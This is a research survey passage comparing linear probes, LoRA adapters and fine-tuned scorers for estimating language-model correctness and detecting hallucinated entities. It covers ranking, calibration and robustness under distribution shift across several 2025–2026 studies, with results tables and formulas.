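To measure what fine-tuning adds, a study has to train a probe and a fine-tuned estimator on the same graded answers. In the comparison by Kapoor's group, fine-tuning clearly beat the probe on open-ended questions, but the probe used the last layer of models from 2023. Several later studies used newer models or better probes, and most found smaller gaps. Ranking and calibration need to be compared separately, because rescaling the estimates usually fixes only calibration.

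### The same probe with and without adapters

The cleanest comparison is between detectors of made-up details in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for detailed answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each of these entities and labelled it as supported or not. A detector gives every token a probability of belonging to a made-up entity, and the entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The maximum is useful because often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

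They trained this detector in two versions. One is an ordinary linear probe. The other, a LoRA probe, also trains adapters in the layers below the one it reads. Both versions read the same layer and learn from the same labels, so the difference between them shows what changing the hidden states is worth. Recall in this table is the share of made-up entities that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. (For mathematics, it is the share of wrong solutions.)

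| Test | Model | AUROC, linear | AUROC, LoRA | Recall, linear | Recall, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.894 | 59% | 68% |
| Long factual answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 | 0.896 | 58% | 68% |
| Long medical answers | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| Trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.918 | 0.965 | 76% | 91% |
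| Trivia | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.845 | 0.885 | 57% | 69% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

The adapters added between 0.01 and 0.05 to AUROC. On long factual answers from the smaller model, the detector missed 32% of the made-up entities with the adapters and 41% without them. Three other models, trained on only 2,000 of their own answers instead of about 25,000 from all five models, gained 0.04 to 0.06 in AUROC on the same kind of question. These results show no sign that adapters need the larger dataset to improve AUROC. Obeso and colleagues did not report ECE, so the experiment doesn't show how the adapters affect calibration.

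The gap might be smaller if the probe read an earlier layer. Both versions read a layer 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in the smaller model. Adapters can carry information from the middle layers to that point, but a frozen model may have discarded some of it by then. A linear probe on a middle layer could pick up that information directly.

Errors in the labels also limit what these results can show. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with Claude on 84%, and in a test with planted errors the labelling system missed 19% of the errors and flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. An estimator with millions of trainable parameters can learn the labeller's systematic errors along with the truth. This probably doesn't explain much of the gain, though, since AUROC rose slightly when the stronger Claude Opus 4 labelled 224 of the test answers instead.

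Fine-tuning helped much less when the detector answered in words. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence back to the model that had written it and asked whether it contained a hallucination. On long answers, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and LoRA training on labelled sentences improved it only marginally. The yes-or-no format alone can't explain this, because Kapoor's best scorer also answered a yes-or-no question. But Kapoor's scorer judged one short answer at a time, while Obeso's detector had to judge a sentence within a long reply. Obeso and colleagues think a different prompt or written reasoning might have helped.

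*Do Language Models know what they know?*, a preliminary post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, reports another disappointing result. Its LoRA scorer, built on Microsoft's phi-4 and trained on about 20,000 examples, was "not substantially better than baselines".

### What the adapters do to the text

A LoRA probe can run while the model writes, which avoids a second pass over the text, but then the adapters also change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

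$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}+\lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q_t\,\|\,p_t\bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the next-token distributions of the original and adapted models at token $t$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two are identical. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the adapted versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave better replies than the original, so a win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

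| Training | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, default setting | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The default setting, used in most of the experiments, has a light penalty based on ordinary next-token prediction. It produced the 0.894 in the first table, but leaving those adapters on while the model writes would make its replies noticeably worse. The KL penalty removed this damage and kept about 90% of the gain in AUROC. The detectors were tested on text written by the original models, so it is uncertain how well they would work on text written by an adapted model, which may be different.

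With a light penalty and the probe on the final layer, adapted models sometimes gave more cautious answers, which looked like an improvement. When asked which band's name is an anagram of "O UGLY NINE", the original model answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which doesn't fit the letters, while the adapted one wrote that it couldn't solve the puzzle. In another case, the adapted model still cited studies on collagen and arthritis but wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. These are anecdotes, and the effect didn't appear when the probe was on an earlier layer.

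Even the better detector is far from reliable. One system used the KL-penalised adapters to stop Llama-3.3-70B at any token that scored above 0.5. On hard factual questions, this reduced the share the model answered from 76% to 19% and raised its accuracy on those it answered from 28% to 50%. As a result, the share of all the questions that it answered correctly fell from about 21% to about 10%.

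### A second full-sized model as scorer

Damani and colleagues found larger gaps between a separate scorer and a probe. The scorer's AUROC was 0.11 higher on HotpotQA and 0.13 higher in their mathematics experiment (0.78 against 0.65). Its ECE was 0.03 lower in both experiments.

The probe on HotpotQA had learned very little. The model was right 63% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.63 would produce a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.23. The probe's score was slightly worse, at 0.24. The 0.11 gap between fine-tuning and such a weak probe is not good evidence of what probes can do.

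The output signal, which is the average probability of the answer's tokens, varied even more between tasks. It ranked HotpotQA answers better than the scorer did, but its AUROC on mathematics was only 0.52. Damani and colleagues note that a model usually settles on its answer while reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer down, it gives the tokens probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

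### Pushing on a frozen hidden state

A probe can also do more than weigh up the numbers in a hidden state. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, measured how firmly a frozen model holds to its answer when something disturbs its last hidden state. Their method, CCPS, works on each token of the answer in turn. It finds the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest, which is the gradient of $-\ln p_t$. If $W_U$ is the output matrix, $p$ the vector of token probabilities and $e_t$ a vector with a 1 for the written token and 0 elsewhere, the gradient and the unit direction are

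$$J=W_U^{\top}(p-e_t),\qquad d=\frac{J}{\lVert J\rVert}$$

CCPS then shifts the hidden state along $d$ in five steps, $h_s=h+\epsilon_s d$ with $\epsilon_s$ = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and recomputes the logits each time. It calculates 75 features from the original and shifted states, such as the entropy of the output and the size of the shift that changes the most probable token. A small neural network estimates P(correct) from these features.

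An example with two candidate tokens shows what the push measures. Suppose the model wrote "Canberra" and the only alternative was "Sydney", with a logit margin of $m$ between them. If $u_C$ and $u_S$ are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, $d$ points from $u_C$ towards $u_S$, and the answer changes when

$$\epsilon=\frac{m}{\lVert u_C-u_S\rVert}$$

This is the logit margin divided by a constant for that pair of words. With a real vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, the features are richer, but they still come only from the last hidden state and the output matrix. CCPS is therefore about as close to output-based methods as to ordinary probes.

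Khanmohammadi and colleagues rebuilt Kapoor's training set, with about 18,500 graded answers in each format, and used four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained Kapoor's prompted LoRA scorer to compare it with CCPS. On open-ended MMLU questions, CCPS had a lower ECE than the LoRA scorer for every model, for example 0.067 against 0.094 for Qwen2.5-14B. On ranking, the LoRA scorer led by 0.016 and 0.027 for the two smaller models, while CCPS led by 0.032 and 0.101 for the two larger ones.

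On multiple-choice questions CCPS led by 0.14 to 0.31, but there are signs that the competing methods weren't working properly:

- Classifiers of Azaria and Mitchell's type had AUROCs close to 0.50 in every test, even on the middle layer. For Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice MMLU, their yes-or-no decisions were right 78% of the time, about as often as the model itself, so they were probably marking nearly every answer as right.
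- Temperature scaling can't change a ranking, yet the AUROC for P(True) and for its temperature-scaled version differed by up to four points.
- The LoRA scorer for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.52 and an ECE of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions after training on thousands of examples.

The comparison also omits a strong baseline for such questions, the probability of the chosen option. CCPS reached 0.771 on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B. Patel's group got 0.805 from the entropy of the option probabilities in a model of the same name, though on a different selection of questions. The open-ended results for the three smaller models are the study's most informative, because the LoRA scorer clearly learned something there. These results suggest that a well-designed classifier on frozen states can roughly match a LoRA scorer at ranking and do a little better on calibration.

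### Probes against stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues make the strongest recent case for probes. They compare probes with what a model says or how probable its words are, but not with a separately trained scorer. In two of their five comparisons, developers had already trained the model with reinforcement learning on related tasks. In this table, "Other signal" means the model's stated confidence for the forecasting tasks and, for mathematics, whichever alternative did best on each measure.

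| Model | Task | AUROC, other signal | AUROC, probe | ECE, other signal | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasting | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasting | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, trained to forecast | Forecasting | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | Contest mathematics | 0.752 | 0.894 | 0.270 | 0.083 |
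| Qwen3-8B, trained with DCPO | Contest mathematics | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.125 | 0.143 |

The forecasting questions ask about events such as where a court hearing will take place, and the prompt usually includes news articles. The probes for the two GLM models were trained on 11,835 graded attempts, and separate validation questions were used to choose the layer and type of probe. GLM-4.7-Flash's probe averaged the hidden states over the prompt and reasoning at layer 28, while GLM-4.5-Air's used attention pooling at layer 18.

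Nobody rescaled the scores for these two models, so the fall in ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 overstates what only a probe can achieve. The AUROC gains of about 0.09 to 0.10 are better evidence of what the probe adds, but part of them may come from leaks. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during the reasoning, which was accessible to the probe. When Sarfati and colleagues kept only the 423 attempts that had no such drafts and had a usable stated confidence, the probe's AUROC lead shrank to 0.055 (confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111). They therefore present this model as evidence for better calibration only. GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote its probability early, but the probe still led by 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149) when those attempts were excluded.

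#### A model already trained to forecast

Eternis-Forecaster 8B is Qwen3-8B trained further with reinforcement learning to make better forecasts. Its stated confidence ranked answers as well as the probe did, and the two differed only in calibration. The stated confidence was nearly accurate below 0.5 but too high above it. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated about 0.75. Temperature scaling couldn't fix an error on only one side of 0.5, but isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities, probably could. If so, the probe would add little for this model beyond a correction fitted to a few hundred graded answers.

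The type of pooling mattered a good deal for calibration. Attention probes ranked the answers well but were persistently overconfident. The best probe used covariance pooling, which records how pairs of learned features vary together over the text. If the rows of $X$ are the hidden states of $N$ tokens, it computes

$$\Phi=\frac1N(XL)^{\top}(XR)$$

where $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices with 64 columns each. The result is a 64-by-64 table of numbers, and a linear layer converts it into a probability. With hidden states of length 4,096, $L$ and $R$ contain about half a million parameters, so this is a small model in its own right.

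Sarfati and colleagues tried 756 combinations of three kinds of pooling, 36 layers and seven positions, and appear to have picked the best one by its results on the test questions. The probe's ECE of 0.044 is therefore probably slightly too low. The probe was still better calibrated than the stated confidence on two outside sets of questions. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on sports news, and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera news.

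Probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so the reasoning added almost nothing to the ranking. Similarly, when the 32-billion-parameter version of the model had to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). A probe may partly be detecting whether the articles contain the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained it and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

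The probe's estimate does respond to evidence, however. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article or inserted a misleading one, the estimate moved in the same direction as the model's stated confidence in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article shifted the stated confidence by more than 0.05, but the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary attempts. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated confidence in 79% of these cases.

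#### Mathematics after calibration training

The mathematics experiment comes closest to comparing probing with fine-tuning, because DCPO trains a model to state its confidence accurately. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced that training on Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on about 4,000 school-level competition problems and tested them on 145 problems from the harder AIME and AMC contests, with four attempts at each. The probes used the hidden state at the last token before the final answer.

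For the DCPO-trained model, the probe ranked answers best, leading the next best signal by 0.064 (confidence interval 0.023 to 0.109). That signal was the average probability of the response's tokens, so the stated confidence, which the training had targeted, scored at most 0.865. After isotonic regression, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. (The paper gives this gap as 0.040, but the two figures differ by 0.018.) Recalibrated confidence could also beat the probes on ECE when the test problems were like the training problems. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the reason to use probes here is that they rank answers better on unfamiliar problems.

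The probe's AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.929 between the two Qwen models, but this doesn't show that DCPO made correctness easier to read. The models gave different answers, so the probes faced different tasks. The problems used to train the probe also overlapped with those used for DCPO, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about the underlying representations for that reason. The 3,000-token limit on solutions may also have affected the results, since any attempts cut off before reaching an answer would have been wrong and easy for a probe to spot.

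The researchers all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, or Eternis, which builds forecasting models, so both companies benefit if probes look useful. Silico, Goodfire's AI agent, ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers checked and edited the results. Although this doesn't make the numbers wrong, it is a reason to want a replication from a group with no product to sell, particularly for the forecasting probe, which was chosen from 756 candidates.

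### The comparisons side by side

In this table, the gap is the fine-tuned estimator's AUROC minus the probe's, so a positive gap means the fine-tuned estimator had the higher AUROC. The table leaves out the GLM models, which had no fine-tuned estimator, and the multiple-choice results for CCPS.

| Study | Model | Task | Probe (AUROC) | Fine-tuned estimator (AUROC) | Gap | ECE, probe / fine-tuned |
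|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Long factual answers | Linear, layer 30 of 32 (0.854) | Same, with LoRA (0.894) | +0.040 | not reported |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Long factual answers | Linear, layer 76 of 80 (0.867) | Same, with LoRA (0.905) | +0.038 | not reported |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Linear, last layer (0.55) | Separate 7B scorer (0.66) | +0.11 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
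| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Linear, last layer (0.65) | Separate 7B scorer (0.78) | +0.13 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended MMLU | CCPS (0.693) | LoRA scorer (0.709) | +0.016 | 0.080 / 0.088 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Open-ended MMLU | CCPS (0.666) | LoRA scorer (0.693) | +0.027 | 0.067 / 0.094 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Mistral-Small-24B | Open-ended MMLU | CCPS (0.714) | LoRA scorer (0.682) | −0.032 | 0.068 / 0.108 |
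| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Open-ended MMLU | CCPS (0.664) | LoRA scorer (0.563) | −0.101 | 0.087 / 0.229 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Forecasting | Covariance, layer 21 of 36 (0.756) | Stated confidence after RL (0.758) | +0.002 | 0.044 / 0.093 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with DCPO | Contest mathematics | Linear, layer 21 of 36 (0.929) | Stated confidence after RL (at most 0.865) | −0.064 or lower | 0.143 / 0.125 |

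Fine-tuning seems to add between 0 and 0.05 AUROC over a reasonably good probe. Both gaps above 0.1 come from comparisons with linear probes on the last layer. The choice of layer could explain much of these larger gaps, since the last layer was the weakest in Azaria and Mitchell's comparison.

The fine-tuned estimators differ as much as the probes do. A separate scorer can reread the whole answer and use a full forward pass to judge it. Stated confidence comes from a model trained mainly to answer correctly, and it usually takes only a few round values, which creates ties and makes the ranking less precise. These limitations may explain part of the probe's lead over stated confidence on contest mathematics, so that result doesn't show that a probe would beat a separate scorer on the same solutions.

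The task probably matters too, since checking a chain of reasoning takes more computation than recognising a doubtful name. Damani and colleagues found their largest gap on mathematics. But adapters added only 0.011 on mathematics for Llama-3.3-70B, the smallest gain in the study that tested it. Those detectors were trained on factual entities, not mathematics, so the adapters could not have learned to check calculations.

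The choice of training answers can affect accuracy more than the choice between probing and fine-tuning. On long answers, linear probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. This gap is more than twice the gain from adapters. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from grading answers like those the system will produce than from adding adapters.

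Neither method is consistently better calibrated. Damani's scorer had the lower ECE, CCPS beat the LoRA scorers, and in the mathematics comparison the better-calibrated method changed once isotonic regression had corrected the stated confidence. Most of these differences are small enough that rescaling on held-out answers could reverse them. A fairer test would train a pooled middle-layer probe and a LoRA scorer on the same graded answers, then rescale both the same way. None of the comparisons in the table does this.

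## Whether each method holds up on new tasks

Trained estimators learn from graded answers to one set of questions, and people then use them on other questions. Researchers call the difference between the two sets distribution shift. An estimator can do well on its own benchmark and fail after a shift, because something other than correctness is usually easier to learn from the grades.

The topic is often easier. Suppose half the training questions are about history, where the generator is right 80% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 30% of the time. An estimator that recognises only the subject gives every history answer 0.8 and every chemistry answer 0.3, so its ECE is zero. A right answer comes from history with probability 0.73, and a wrong one comes from chemistry with probability 0.78. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

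$$0.73\times0.78+\tfrac12\,(0.73\times0.22+0.27\times0.78)\approx0.75$$

That would be a respectable result in most of the comparisons above. But the same estimator has an AUROC of 0.5 on history questions alone, and its scores on law questions depend on whether they look more like history or chemistry questions.

Another shortcut is to rely on the form of the answers. If a generator answers "yes" too often, a probe can do well on yes-or-no questions by marking every "yes" as doubtful, but this doesn't help when the answer is the name of a city. Testing on held-out questions from the same dataset reveals neither shortcut, because those questions contain the same regularities.

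### Probes that work on one task only

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, measured the loss in two older models. They trained probes on hidden states from a middle layer and tested each one on the other datasets. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Trained on | Exam questions | Reading comprehension | Common sense |
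|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.718 | 0.671 | 0.547 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.663 | 0.746 | 0.534 |
| Common sense | 0.547 | 0.520 | 0.776 |

Training on exam questions transferred fairly well to reading comprehension, and vice versa, but training on common sense transferred to neither. Training on exam questions and reading comprehension together did not help with common sense either (AUROC 0.548). Mistral-7B did better, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.66 between common sense and the other two tasks.

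Ha and Vo cite a possible explanation. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states contain several task-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. On this view, a probe transfers only between tasks that need similar skills. The table is consistent with that, but it is hard to predict which tasks will count as similar. For example, it isn't obvious why recalling facts for an exam should be closer to reading a passage than to common sense.

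Adding token probabilities and entropies to the hidden states improved transfer in most cases but worsened it in some. Ha and Vo think the probe sometimes gave these few features too little weight compared with the 4,096 hidden-state values.

Changing who wrote the text can matter as much as changing the task. Much early evidence for probes came from true and false statements that researchers had written or generated from tables. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) built more realistic test sets for two open models. It confirmed the earlier findings only in part, and found that generalising to text the models had written themselves remained difficult.

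### Nineteen features on seven datasets

Most papers on probes change the features, the training data and the grading at once, so it is hard to tell which choice improved the results. Srey and colleagues varied them separately. They used five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They took about 1,000 answers from each dataset and trained a linear probe on each of 19 kinds of feature.

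Some features were raw hidden states, either from the answer's last token or averaged over all its tokens and layers. The lookback ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the prompt and how much to the answer so far:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}}+A_{\text{answer}}}$$

Other features compress the model's activity into a few numbers. Internal variance has just three: the entropy of the token probabilities and two measures of how much the hidden state changes between layers. One of these, circular variance, compares directions:

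$$V=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert\bar h_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar h_l$ is the average hidden state at layer $l$. The value of $V$ is zero when the vectors at every layer point the same way, and grows as they spread out.

Simple features performed well on familiar data. Averaged over all models and datasets, the AUROC was 0.828 for the mean hidden state, 0.824 for the lookback ratio and 0.756 for internal variance. With the best features, small neural networks improved little on linear probes, and they generally did worse when the test data differed from the training data. Probes needed few labels. Training on 128 to 256 graded answers gave a useful AUROC, and more answers improved it modestly.

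Qwen-3-8B's probes were then tested on datasets they weren't trained on. The second column below gives the average AUROC on a different dataset in the same format as the training data, and the third gives it on datasets in a different format.

| Feature | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Mean hidden state | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last-token hidden state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
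| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities at every layer | 0.676 | 0.554 |

The lookback ratio fell from first place to near chance. Attention patterns probably differ a lot between a one-letter answer and a name, so a probe on them can easily learn the format. Internal variance performed almost as well as before, and its three numbers can hold little information about a dataset's topics or style.

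Compression alone isn't enough to make a probe hold up on new tasks, as the last row shows. A linear probe on a single number can learn only a cutoff and whether high values are good or bad, and it sometimes got the direction wrong. A probe on entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.42 across formats, which is worse than guessing. With Gemma-3-12B, raw hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of individual features changed substantially. Internal variance is therefore promising for new tasks but not yet dependable.

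A probe can also learn the wrong thing if the answers it trains on are graded inaccurately. On one set of science questions, grades from a common measure of word overlap matched a human grader's on 55% of answers, while grades from a language model judge matched on 94%. Across three short-answer datasets, probes trained on the judge's grades had the highest AUROCs.

### From short benchmarks to long answers

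Srey and colleagues also tried a much larger shift. They trained probes on the roughly 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets, then had three models write long answers about 500 subjects, including people, books and cities. A language model split each text into individual claims, and another graded them. The table gives the average AUROC over eight groups of subjects.

| Estimator | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
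|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token hidden state, trained on short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Last-token hidden state, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance, trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Ten highest probabilities per layer, trained on short answers | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Entropy of token probabilities, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
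| Semantic entropy from five samples, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Raw hidden states were close to useless on these long answers. Internal variance did better for Qwen and Llama, but it never beat plain entropy, one of its three components, which the model's outputs already provide. The training may therefore have added nothing here. Results also varied by subject. For Qwen, internal variance had an AUROC of 0.78 on films and 0.59 on historical events.

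For Qwen, the probe trained on biography claims did worse even on a second set of biographies. Its AUROC was 0.78 on held-out claims from the original source and 0.65 on the second set. The prompt for the second set asked for "a bio" instead of "a paragraph bio", but that is probably not the whole cause, because the second set also covered different people and its grader lacked the reference evidence used for the first. Grading errors caused by missing evidence would also lower every figure in the table, since none of the eight groups had reference evidence.

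### Hard problems and wrong programs

Code makes it easier to see what a probe has learned, because tests show whether a program works and a model can write several programs for one problem. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) uses code to compare frozen-weight probes with P(True). Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each one with a single word. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming-contest puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). Some of the contest problems were available in Python, C++ and Java. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests.

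| Model | Estimator | Same language | New language | Contest to practical | Practical to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | P(True) | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.656 | 0.697 |
| gpt-oss-20b | P(True) | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.648 | 0.721 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.575 | 0.690 |

In the languages they were trained on, the probes beat P(True) by 0.12 and 0.16 for the two models. In a new language, the lead shrank to 0.035 for one model, which could be chance, and disappeared for the other. On a new benchmark, the probes scored below P(True) in three of four cases. P(True) has no training data of its own, so its score changes only when the test problems get easier or harder to judge.

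Much of the probe's success came from recognising hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read the problem before the model had written any code had an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.895 for one that read the finished program. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, the finished-program probe's AUROC was 0.62. The gpt-oss probe had learned more about the programs themselves. Its AUROC on the same test was 0.78, but this fell to 0.62 in a new language. Such probes can help to decide which problems need testing, but they are poor at choosing the best of several solutions.

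Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's own verdict on a program was right. For this they adapted a method that looks for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. It takes the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$ from two programs and copies part of the second into the first:

$$h'=h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

The columns of $R$ are six directions, and training adjusts them until the model gives the first program the second one's verdict. A small probe then takes only the six numbers $R^{\top}h$ as input. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe and an ordinary one both had AUROCs of about 0.76 in familiar languages. In a new language, the six-number probe fell to 0.728 and the ordinary one to 0.668. Probes on six random directions reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the choice of directions mattered, not just their number.

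The advantage was limited to that setting. With gpt-oss, the method did not reliably outperform ordinary probes. It also did no better at predicting whether the program itself was correct. When the six-number probe was trained on contest problems and tested on practical ones, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts was 0.485, about chance level.

### From French to other languages

A change of human language keeps the questions the same and alters only the words, so it is a milder test. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a linear probe on a model's answers in French and applied it to five other languages. The probe averages the hidden states of the answer's last token over all layers, with a learned weight for each layer. These are AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on a set of short factual questions, next to those of probes trained on the test language itself:

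| Probe | French | English | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on French | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Trained on the test language | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Spanish and Russian lost almost nothing, so they must share some signal of correctness with French. Japanese lost 0.23, even though a probe trained on Japanese did better than any other probe in the table. On a second dataset, drawn from exam questions, every language lost between 0.03 and 0.08. When the researchers removed layers from the probe's average, the middle layers mattered most.

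Kyriakou and colleagues say that ranking gets worse the further a language is from the training language. This fits the results for Spanish and Japanese but doesn't explain why Russian transferred better than English. They link calibration to the gap between the model's accuracy in the two languages. A probe trained on a language where 27% of answers are right will tend to give estimates that are too high in a language where fewer are right. But the accuracy gap can't be the only cause, because on the exam questions the probe's ECE rose from 0.16 in French to 0.42 in Russian, while the model's accuracy fell only from 27% to 22%.

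A length-adjusted answer probability, which requires no training, ranked the short factual answers about as well as the probe in Spanish and Russian and much better in Japanese (0.81 against 0.64). Its raw values were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56 to 0.62 in these languages, against 0.16 to 0.20 for the probe. Nobody rescaled either score, and doing so could easily remove part of the probe's calibration advantage.

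### Fine-tuned confidence near and far from the training data

Fine-tuning could in principle avoid these problems, because it can teach a model to examine each question instead of just reading its existing hidden states. To see what it teaches in practice, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option. They trained LoRA adapters and a linear output layer together, so the hidden states could change. The adapted models could no longer answer questions, so they are in effect separate models for scoring difficulty.

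The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training data left out whole topics. For example, models trained on 18 areas of medicine had to predict their accuracy in ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. The models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy before training (0.04), but after training the average correlation on the left-out topics was 0.73.

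Yax and colleagues then asked whether the estimates followed accuracy itself or something related to it. Their candidate was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are over $M$ options:

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all the options are equally likely.

On medical questions, the estimates tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, their correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. In arithmetic, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

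The researchers attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Their arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set had harder multiplications and easy additions, while ophthalmology is a separate subject. Further tests supported this explanation. Across the ten models, training on arithmetic produced estimates that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Over about 38,000 test questions, estimates were closer to accuracy when the training set contained similar questions, and closer to consistency when it didn't.

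Arithmetic may also be a special case. A model's arithmetic mistakes probably follow rules, such as failing when the numbers have many digits, and an estimator can learn a rule and apply it to new sums. No similar rule connects gaps in a model's knowledge of eyes with gaps in its knowledge of skin.

#### Why confident errors go undetected

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. An estimator that follows consistency gives both cases the same high score.

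On new tasks, it still makes sense for a model to base its confidence on how consistently it chooses the same answer. A competent model is usually right when its answers are consistent, and it can measure that consistency on any question. But a model can hold a false belief as consistently as a true one. Detecting the error requires information independent of that belief, such as a record of the model's mistakes on similar questions. Grades provide this record only near the training data. Cheang's group found much the same with associated errors, which neither their probes nor a model trained to decline questions caught reliably.

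The order of learning also fits this account. On science and medicine, the models' estimates followed consistency early in training. Later they matched the models' accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on topics left out of training they stayed closer to consistency than to accuracy, so the later gains were mostly memorisation.

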